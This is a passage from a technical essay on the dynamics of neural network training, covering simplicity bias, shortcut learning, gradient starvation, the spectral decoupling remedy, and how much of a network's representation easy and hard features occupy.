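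Staged learning is not universal. Large random initial weights shorten the plateaus and blur the stages. Tanh networks begin with a single component but probably do not go on to move from saddle to saddle. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, with simulations for deeper ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* extends part of the theory to deeper networks. It reports that, along the best route away from the first saddle, the strongest component of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which makes it at least twice as large at layer 16.

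### What "simple" can mean

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn and rely on simpler features first. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. For the second premise, it helps to distinguish three of them.

A network may learn a feature early because it is easy to compute. Measures of this ease include the number of units needed to compute the feature and the leap that Abbe and colleagues defined. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites Kalimeris and colleagues' finding that, early in training, a linear classifier accounts well for the predictions of a highly nonlinear network. Networks also often fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

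A feature may also be easy to read from the input because of how it appears in the data, for example if it is large, bright or repeated over many pixels. The parity of two brightly lit corners is easy to read but awkward to compute, while a single faint pixel that reveals the answer is hard to read but easy to compute.

Finally, a feature may simply be frequent. A bold mark that appears on one photograph in a thousand is easy to read and to compute, but it contributes little to the average slope. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition that combines frequency with strength. Suppose a fraction α of bird photographs show the bird against its usual background. Those photographs push the network towards using the background and the rest push against it, which leaves a net push proportional to α − (1 − α), or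 2α − 1. The network learns the background first if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s is the strength of the background feature and β_c is the strength of the bird itself. When 95 per cent of the photographs match, the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At 60 per cent it needs to be five times as strong.

The proof applies to very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Fazla and Hashemi also leave "strength" undefined, so the inequality can't be used to predict the order on a new dataset until someone finds a way to measure strength. They did observe the order it describes in an image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land birds and water birds, usually on matching backgrounds. For land birds on land, the classifier's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

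### When the less predictive feature wins

A network may rely more on a pattern that is easy to extract than on one that predicts the answer better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

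In one study of shortcut learning, researchers generated data with two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut, and embedded both in an input of 100 numbers. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. They could make the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, or make the core feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network. Because both features carried information, even a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent, so they measured how much more the trained network relied on it.

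When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as large in the input. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, which fits the example of Saxe and colleagues, where the slow component eventually catches up. Learning a feature earlier is therefore not enough to produce lasting over-reliance on it. Something about nonlinear networks has to preserve the early advantage, and gradient starvation is one candidate.

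Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias for an idealised two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ is the average example's distance from the boundary between the classes. If the core feature is 90 per cent predictive and the shortcut 85 per cent, their μ values are 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. Just above 1.24 the shortcut's advantage is tiny, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure they used and falls to zero where the two products are equal.

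The effect also appeared in images. A standard image classifier that had to use the colours of a circle and a square relied too much on the circle when it was four times as large, even though its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting. These experiments show that predictive value alone doesn't determine which feature a network relies on. They support the second premise only indirectly, because they measured what trained networks rely on rather than the order in which they learned it.

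### More data can change the winner

The advantage of an easy feature also depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples, its length is

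cost of the rule + N × cost of corrections per example

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per example to correct its errors, while a complex feature takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut takes fewer bits in total, 600 compared with 1,100. The totals are equal at 2,250 examples, and by 10,000 the complex feature takes 2,000 bits compared with 5,100 for the shortcut.

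To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was an easy clue, but less reliable than its shape. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they relied on shape. In another version, each image had a watermark, a small pattern of pixels along one edge. The watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but the networks had to memorise many of them. With more data, the networks shifted from shape to the watermarks, even though only shape would have worked in new conditions.

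The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the experiments. Adding noise to the colour clue made the networks switch earlier, and adding more watermarks made them switch later. However, the switch was gradual in the networks, while it is sudden in the theory.

The result is a little less surprising because Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's complexity from how much data a network needs to learn it, so the "simple" rule is by definition quick to learn. The prediction could still have failed, because they measured each feature's complexity on separate data where no other feature was informative.

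For entrenchment, the more serious limitation is that the experiment used a new network for each amount of data. A network that sees 10,000 examples from the start and ends up using shape may never have adopted a colour rule. The experiment shows that whether a network adopts a shortcut depends on the amount of data, but it doesn't test whether a network that has already adopted one will give it up when more data arrive.

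### The optimiser and the batch size

Learning order depends on the optimiser as well as the data. Developers have used the optimiser Muon for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon splits each layer's update matrix into components and rescales them all to the same size, so a strong component in the gradient moves the weights no further than a weak one.

In the linear network, Muon reverses the order, so the weaker component finishes first. If a and b both grow at a constant rate of 1 from near zero, then u is about t² and reaches its target s at time √s, which is 1.73 for s = 3 and 1.00 for s = 1. (These times are not comparable with those for SGD, because the two methods need different learning rates.) *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes this effect as a loss of simplicity bias, since Muon avoids the saddles and learns everything at once.

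One experiment compared SGD and Muon on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position also gave away the answer. SGD relied on the digit's shape alone for longer, and in its final network shape counted for more than the pixel, while with Muon the pixel counted for more. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy on digits without it, because SGD learns the strongest feature first and shape was the stronger feature. Once the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, that preference hurt SGD, and Muon did better because it learns features more evenly. These accuracies were each network's best at any point in training, so the comparison doesn't show that either optimiser would have stayed at that level.

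SGD had a clearer advantage on a second task. The network had to map four numbers to four output vectors, but each number could be presented on any of seven input channels and its vector produced on any of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels. SGD learned a single mapping shared by all the channels, which worked on the 35 unseen pairings. A simplified form of Muon also fitted the training pairings perfectly, but it memorised them separately and failed on the rest. Dragutinović and colleagues report that a small transformer trained with Muon similarly failed to generalise to unseen data.

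Batch size may also affect which patterns are learned first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a game in which the training examples form a population. An example's strategy is defined by which part of the network its gradient mainly strengthens, either one that detects a shortcut or one that detects a core feature (a feature that always gives the right answer). A strategy succeeds to the extent that the overall update also lowers the loss on that example, and successful strategies spread. Occasional random switches between strategies represent the noise in training.

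Li and colleagues find in their analysis that using the full training set at every step favours the shortcut over the long run, while small random batches favour the core feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks learned the shortcut, colour, quickly, but the core feature, shape, later became dominant. This is evidence that the first pattern learned does not always keep its lead. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and adding noise to the images increased it. The theory assumes that the network already contains two separate parts, one for each feature, so it offers a possible explanation of how an established core feature overtakes a shortcut, but not of how the core feature becomes established. If early reliance on colour prevents the shape detector from forming at all, the theory does not apply.

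### Low-hanging fruit or global simplicity

The low-hanging fruit prior is the hypothesis that SGD, by repeatedly taking the quickest available reduction in loss, ends up with a different kind of solution from the most compact one. A prior here is a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Training would find an easily learned rule, keep it, and add more such rules to reduce the remaining loss. The result would look more like a collection of shallow heuristics than a single elegant algorithm.

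Suppose one solution has two parts, each with ten on-off settings, and each part lowers the loss by itself. Another solution has 15 settings, which lower the loss only when all of them are right. The first solution is larger, but a blind search would need to try at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations to find it, against 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for the second. SGD does better than blind search, but under the leap conjecture it would also find the first solution sooner. With d inputs, a leap of ten takes about d⁹ steps and a leap of 15 about d¹⁴.

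The rival view is that training approximates a preference for globally simple solutions. On this view, a simple function corresponds to many more weight settings than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple function, whatever route it takes. The best-known evidence comes from Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) recounts, estimated how often each function would appear among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data perfectly. These probabilities correlated well with how often SGD-based training found each function.

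That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the path of training determines everything. But a correlation can have exceptions, and the important ones here are tasks whose compact solution has no useful intermediate stages, as seems to be the case with parity. The parity of 20 bits can be defined in one line, but SGD has almost no chance of learning it when those bits are among 100 inputs. A defender of global simplicity could reply that parity is not simple for a neural network, because few settings of the weights compute it. That may well be right, but it makes the meaning of "simple" depend on the architecture and makes the view harder to test.

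The Muon experiments are harder for the global view to explain, because if the final network depended only on how many weight settings produce each function, changing the optimiser should not have changed which feature dominated. The experiments also don't support the cruder form of the low-hanging fruit prior, since SGD went step by step and still found the compact mapping that all the channels shared. Greedy learning and global simplicity can give the same result when each useful step is also part of the compact solution, but their results differ when the early steps lead towards another solution.

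### When the simple pattern is the right one

The simple pattern a network learns first is not necessarily a shortcut. It often generalises, because memorising individual examples usually takes a more complicated function than learning the regularity behind them. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* credits the preference for simple features with reducing overfitting, but notes that it can hurt performance on harder or noisier tasks. In the watermark experiment, digit shape was the simpler and more robust feature, and the networks that did worst in new conditions were those with enough data to learn something more complex.

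This objection doesn't refute the second premise, which is about how quickly a pattern is learned, not how good it is. It does make the conclusion less worrying, because an early pattern that persists may be the one a developer would have chosen. Problems arise when the fastest pattern to learn isn't the best one. The experiments provide little evidence of how common this is, because Hermann and colleagues set the predictivity and availability of their synthetic features themselves, and researchers assembled Waterbirds specifically to make background and bird compete.

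## How a learned pattern weakens the training signal for its rivals

In the linear network Saxe and colleagues studied, the strong component does not slow the weak one. The third premise requires some interference between patterns, which the loss can cause.

### Margins and the size of the gradient

Classifiers usually train on a loss called cross-entropy. In a task with two classes, let y be the correct answer, +1 or −1, and let ŷ be the network's raw output before it becomes a probability. The margin, m = yŷ, is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to the margin has the size

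1 / (1 + e^m)

which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At a margin of 0 the slope is 0.5. At a margin of 5 it is about 0.0067, some 75 times less. Every weight's gradient on that example contains this factor, so a weight that contributed nothing to the margin loses as much signal as the weights that produced it.

The signal left for a rival depends on how many examples the learned pattern gets wrong. Suppose a grass detector gives the right answer on 95 of 100 photographs. If the network uses only grass, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.94 on those 95 photographs and −2.94 on the other five. The network gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.05 on each of the 95 and 0.95 on each of the five. A shape detector that would be right on all 100 receives a total signal of 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, half of it from the five photographs that the grass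 detector gets wrong. That total is 19 per cent of the 50 it received before the network learned about grass.

### A fast shortcut and a slow pathway

With squared loss, we can easily calculate how long the resulting delay lasts. Let the answer y be +1 or −1 equally often. A shortcut s, also +1 or −1, has correlation r with y, so r = 0.9 means it is right 95 per cent of the time. A second input, x, always equals y but reaches the output only through two successive weights, a and b. The network's output is cs + abx, where c is the weight on the shortcut, and the loss is half the average squared error.

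The shortcut needs only one weight, c, which adjusts quickly. For any given value of ab, the best value of c is r(1 − ab). If c stays at that value, the slow pathway follows

da/dt = b(1 − r²)(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − r²)(1 − ab)

The shortcut therefore multiplies the pathway's growth rate by 1 − r². While ab is small, a and b grow exponentially at a rate of 1 − r², so each takes about ln 50 / (1 − r²) units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5.

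| Correlation r | Shortcut is right | Growth rate | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | – | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.19 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.02 | 197 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | never |

The table ignores the factor 1 − ab, which would add about 4 per cent to each time. The 19 per cent at r = 0.9 matches the grass example because, for a shortcut that is right with probability p, both losses reduce the rival's signal to 4p(1 − p) of its original size.

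In this model, an imperfect shortcut only delays the rival pathway. The shortcut eventually disappears, because c = r(1 − ab) falls to zero as ab approaches 1. It survives only if training stops before then, but at r = 0.99 the pathway needs fifty times as long as it would without the shortcut.

A perfect shortcut keeps its rival from being learned. If c starts at zero and approaches 1 at its natural speed, a and b grow from 0.01 to only about 0.027 before the error is gone. Their product is then less than a thousandth of its target, and further training doesn't increase it.

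### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. (The term has since acquired a second meaning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, where a group of sampled answers that all fail or all succeed provides no gradient.)

They considered a class in which every example has one feature and a fraction λ of the examples also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. For a two-layer network with favourable initial weights, they proved that when training stops, the second feature adds at most λ times as much to the output as the first. Suppose λ is 0.1 and training stops once the network is 99 per cent confident on every example in the class. The network is then at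 most 61 per cent confident on an example that has only the second feature. Training on to 99.99 per cent raises this limit only to 72 per cent. The bound reflects both the second feature's rarity and competition from the first, since a network would learn a rare feature slowly even without a rival.

Researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained an image classifier on the result. It correctly classified every new photograph altered in the same way, but only 43.2 per cent of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. This is expected when brightness perfectly predicts the label during training. But the test doesn't show whether the network failed to learn the animals' shapes or learned them and gave them little weight. Researchers can check this by retraining only the last layer.

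Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Each feature has a strength s, which measures how prominent it is in the training data as the untrained network processes them, and a response z, which measures how much the network's outputs use it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In other words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. Their Theorem 2 proves that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are coupled, meaning that single examples contain a mixture of both.

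The proof assumes two classes, two weakly coupled features and a very wide network whose internal features stay fixed, so that the output is a linear function of the weights. The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay. Under these assumptions the loss has a single minimum, and training approaches it from any starting point. The strong feature would therefore suppress the weak one even if the network had learned the weak one first. This supports the third premise but gives less support to the argument for entrenchment, because the suppression depends on which feature is stronger, not on which was learned first.

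Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect without these assumptions in an ordinary two-layer network. The training points formed two interlocking crescents on a plane, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary. Moving the points had removed the exceptions, much as raising r to 1 does in the example above.

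Like simplicity bias, starvation can reduce overfitting, and both papers suggest that it may partly explain why neural networks generalise well. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by finding the arrows. Learning to find them is harmless in itself, but it leaves no further training signal for learning chess.

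### Spectral decoupling

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's raw outputs:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖ŷ‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖ŷ‖² is the sum of the squared outputs over the training examples. Cross-entropy alone always falls as the margin grows, but with the penalty each example has a best margin, about 1.63 when λ is 0.1. Extra confidence from a feature the network already uses therefore soon raises the loss, while a new feature that helps the examples with small margins still lowers it. In the linearised network, the penalty removes the coupling between features entirely.

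If a shortcut is right on every example and equally strong in each, it can bring all of them to the best margin by itself, leaving no training signal for a rival even with the spectral decoupling penalty. The penalty should help most when the dominant feature is wrong or weak on some examples.

Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary between the crescents. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested it on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. Some labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. On coloured images without a digit, it and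 the ordinarily trained network both followed the colour, but it was much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the settings for these results using the test images. One setting delayed the penalty by 450 training steps. By then the network had presumably learned to use colour, so its early reliance on colour did not prevent it from learning to use shape once the loss changed.

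On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network had to tell blond hair from dark. It could use gender as a shortcut, because blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training images. Reliance on such shortcuts is measured by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. This required a modified penalty with four settings, which Pezeshki and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy.

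Later measurements found smaller gains. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training, and this alone brought its worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 72.8 per cent. They also tested Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. They chose settings using data that identified the groups in one set of tests, and without such data in the other.

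| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | Ordinary, groups unknown | Spectral decoupling, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the gains are fairly consistent, at 7 to 13 percentage points. Most of the original improvement on CelebA seems to have come from comparison with a weak baseline.

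In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) tested the method on images of prostate tissue. They added small blank squares to 25 per cent of the benign training images and 2.5 per cent of the cancerous ones, then reversed the association in the test images. The simple penalty did not help. The modified version raised accuracy from 75.2 to 83.7 per cent, but only after extensive tuning on the test images, and small changes to the settings removed much of the gain.

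The method worked better on unaltered images from another hospital, where even the simple penalty raised accuracy by 9.5 points. Part of this gain probably came from lower sensitivity to differences in how the hospitals stain tissue. In a third test, on chest X-rays, most patients without COVID-19 came from a single medical centre, so a network could do well by recognising where an image was taken. Adding that centre's images to the training data reduced performance by almost the same amount with or without spectral decoupling. Pohjonen and colleagues concluded that the method had not prevented the shortcut, which was especially easy to learn.

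Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), the method that performed best on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++.

### Gradients that never reach zero

Cross-entropy gradients shrink but never reach zero, which suggests that no pattern can block a rival permanently. The slow pathway's behavior partly supports this. When there is a perfect shortcut, the pathway's weights never reach 0.5 with squared loss, but with cross-entropy they do after about 57 units of time, compared with 8 when there is no shortcut.

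The delay grows extremely fast with the strength of the shortcut. If the shortcut is twice as large in the input, the pathway needs about 1.8 million units of time. For a shortcut of size B, each unit of margin it gains multiplies a and b by e^(1/B²). They grow fiftyfold once the shortcut has gained a margin of 3.9 when B is 1, but 15.6 when B is 2. Each unit of margin takes almost three times as long as the last, because the slope has shrunk. In principle the shortcut no longer blocks the pathway, but no real training run would last long enough for the difference to matter.

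Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this slow drift leads for linear classifiers when some setting of the weights gets every training example right. Under cross-entropy, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin on any example as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the remaining error in direction is proportional to 1/log t, so the loss can be tiny long before the direction has settled. For example, the error in direction at step 1,000 doesn't halve until about step 1,000,000.

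Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, applied this to shortcuts. In their simplest task, one feature always predicts the label correctly, a shortcut does so with probability p, and the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut no weight. But during training, the shortcut's share of the output declines only as 1/log t, and more slowly the more reliable the shortcut is. If p is 0.95 and the loss is e^(−m), where m is the margin, which behaves much like cross-entropy at large margins, the shortcut's weight rises to about 1.47 and stays there, so its share declines only because the reliable feature's weight keeps growing. The shortcut's weight is 24 per cent of the reliable feature's after 1,000 units of time, 11 per cent after a million and 5.5 per cent after a trillion.

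To test whether neural networks show the same effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images. They added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other, so that overall it did not help predict the label. They then made a second training set by repeating the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The repetition added no new images and left the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

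This drift helps only if the maximum-margin solution is better than the network's current one. Puli and colleagues describe a task where it isn't. One input equals the label exactly, a shortcut ten times as large matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and the other 298 inputs are noise. A linear model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. But its accuracy was below 40 per cent on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The training loss was about a billionth, so the model was not stuck at a poor local minimum.

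Because the shortcut is large in the input, a small weight on it produces large margins on most examples. The model can then fit the exceptions by memorising their noise, using small weights spread over many inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that, when exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. More training would bring the model closer to that solution, so in such a task the shortcut persists regardless of which feature the model learns first.

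Spectral decoupling still works in this task, even though a technical assumption in the original theory fails. Puli and colleagues attribute its success to the way it pushes all the margins to be equal. A model that relies on the shortcut has different margins on ordinary examples and exceptions, while a model that uses the perfect feature can have the same margin on every example. Other losses that even out the margins also reduced reliance on shortcuts. The success of spectral decoupling is therefore not strong evidence that gradient starvation caused the problem.

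### Networks with several kinds of input

A multimodal network takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images and text. Each modality usually has its own part of the network, but all the parts share one loss, so the part that learns faster can remove the error that would have trained the slower one.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures this effect directly in networks for graphs whose nodes carry several modalities. In one design, all signals had to pass through shared layers, and the gradient for images, the weaker modality, faded quickly. The shared layers could have caused this. A second design let each modality bypass them, and the image gradient rose at first but faded early as the dominant modality removed most of the shared error. Giving each modality its own loss sustained the image gradient. A fading gradient can also mean that a component has finished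 learning, so these measurements alone don't establish that the network had more to learn from the images.

*Modality Competition* (2022) gives a two-phase mathematical account. First, for each class, small differences in the random initial weights give one modality an early lead, and the network learns that modality's feature quickly while barely learning the others. The neurons that the leading modality activates then converge on it and do not learn the other modalities. The proof concerns a simplified network, but it shows that the winner depends partly on the initial weights, which the linearised theory of gradient starvation does not capture.

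### Experts that the router stops choosing

An early lead can also reinforce itself when a network's own computation determines which of its parts get trained. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. The other experts compute nothing for that token and get no gradient from it. If the router sends slightly more tokens to one expert early on, that expert improves faster, and training then pushes the router to send it even more. Without a correction, a few experts may end up processing almost all tokens while the rest stay close to their initial state. Reinforcement learning has a similar loop, since a model gets feedback only on the actions it takes.

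Expert collapse differs from gradient starvation because the unchosen experts receive no signal from a token even when the chosen expert handles it badly and the loss is large. Collapse is therefore an example of a self-reinforcing lead, but it does not support the claim that a pattern weakens its rivals by removing the error.

Developers commonly add a balancing term to the loss. One version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router gives it, sums the products and multiplies by the number of experts. With eight experts, the term is 1 if the load is even and 8 if one expert receives everything. Its gradient lowers the probabilities of overused experts, so the others receive tokens to learn from. But the term penalises every uneven allocation, including one in which an expert handles more tokens because it is better at them.

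## How much of a network's representation early patterns occupy

The fourth premise starts with the claim that early patterns gain a large share of the representation. This could mean at least four things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the others:

- The pattern explains much of the variance in the network's activity, so the units respond very differently depending on whether it is present.
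- The pattern drives the output.
- The pattern uses up capacity, leaving too little room for other patterns.
- The pattern keeps others out, so they never form or never affect the output.

A feature can explain most of a layer's variance without taking up more units or affecting the output more than another feature does. For example, a layer might have two units with activities 3e and h, where e and h are unrelated features that are each +1 or −1 equally often. The units' variances are 9 and 1, so e explains 90 per cent of the layer's variance. But each feature takes up one unit, and neither prevents the layer from representing the other. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1/3 and the second by 1, the two features also affect the output equally.

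### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to predict several features of the same input, each through a separate output. The network therefore had to learn all of the features, whereas in gradient starvation features compete to predict a single label.

In their first experiment, a four-layer network received 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, the hard feature was the parity of four others, and the remaining 27 bits were noise. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Let φ be the layer's activity and f the feature's value, both measured from their averages. Linear regression finds the list of numbers v for which fv best predicts φ. The share of variance explained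 is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ − fv‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

In the two-unit example, this gives 0.9 for e and 0.1 for h.

The trained network computed both features perfectly on unseen inputs. But the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's representation and the hard one only around 5 per cent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results. Most units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

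The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. If the two features had been dividing a fixed amount of space, one could not have grown without the other shrinking. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that there is some cooperative pressure between them. One guess is that the larger weights needed for the hard feature also amplify the easy feature's signal in the layers they share.

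The hard feature still affected the network's answers as effectively as the easy one, despite its small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, and added or subtracted a multiple of it. This reversed the network's answers about that feature, and changed its answers about the other feature only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answers took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one. The same is true in the two-unit example, where reversing e means moving the first unit by 6 and reversing h means moving the second by 2.

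### Learning order and the many ways to encode parity

The easy feature was both simpler and learned earlier, so either property could explain its larger share of the representation. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance even though it was learned second.

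Part of the remaining gap comes from the measure. A network can represent a single bit in essentially one way, but it can compute parity through many different intermediate steps. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of the 16 settings of the four bits, active only for that setting. Even if the layer serves only to compute parity, parity explains just a fifteenth of its variance, or about 7 per cent. The rest is variation among settings with the same parity.

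Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression using every setting of the four bits instead of only their parity. This version counts any activity pattern that depends only on those bits.

| Training order | Parity compared with the easy feature | All settings of the four bits compared with the easy feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far smaller share | Still a much smaller share |
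| Hard feature first | Smaller share, but a narrower gap | About equal, sometimes slightly larger |

The gap disappeared only when the researchers both changed the training order and counted every way of encoding the hard feature. This is good evidence that learning a feature earlier increases its share, since the networks in both rows ended up computing the same two features. It is also evidence that a large share can have other causes, so one cannot infer from the easy feature's share in a finished network that the network learned it first.

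Training the hard feature first in the order swap only delayed the use of the easy feature, whose signal was already present in the untrained network. Before any training, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about individual bits.

Other factors also affect how much of the representation's variance a feature explains. Features present in 10 per cent of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence generally explained more. Deeper networks tended to have larger gaps in explained variance between easy and hard features.

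The feature a network represents most strongly is not always the one it learned first. When networks were trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects in images, they learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly. In the experiment with bits, moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) combined with Adam gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training. Earlier in the same runs, the easy feature still dominated after the network had learned the hard one well.

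### Whether a large share is a bias

Lampinen and colleagues called these differences biases, but in *Representation biases* they consider the objection that the word is misleading. According to this objection, the features require different computations, so there is no reason to expect equal variance, and the differences have real effects, such as on how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. They accept much of this and place the bias mainly in the conclusions researchers draw. Researchers often simplify a network by keeping only its principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. In one of the paper's networks, keeping two components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

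The objection also matters for entrenchment. The network performed both tasks perfectly, and nobody has named a measure on which equal shares would be better. This gives no reason to think the hard feature should have had a larger share of the representation, as the word "bias" implies. By the definition used here, the easy feature is dominant but not entrenched.

Dominance may still affect what the network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of their finished networks, using a new label that depended equally on the easy and hard features. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when each predicted the label only weakly, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive.

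The two-unit example suggests why. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it reads from, so a weight on the first unit grows three times as fast as a weight on the second. A weight of the same size also contributes three times as much to the output, so the easy feature's contribution at first grows nine times as fast. If the features are very predictive, the easy one removes most of the error before the hard one has grown much. Enough error remains for both to reach their best weights if the features are weak. In this example, a large share of the variance gives a feature an advantage when it competes with another to predict the same label.

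### Digits and vehicles

The strongest evidence that one feature can keep another from affecting the output comes from an experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Each image had a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks, so a network could use either half of the image to tell the classes apart. The digits were much easier to classify, since a linear classifier reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy on them alone but only 68.9 per cent on the vehicles alone.

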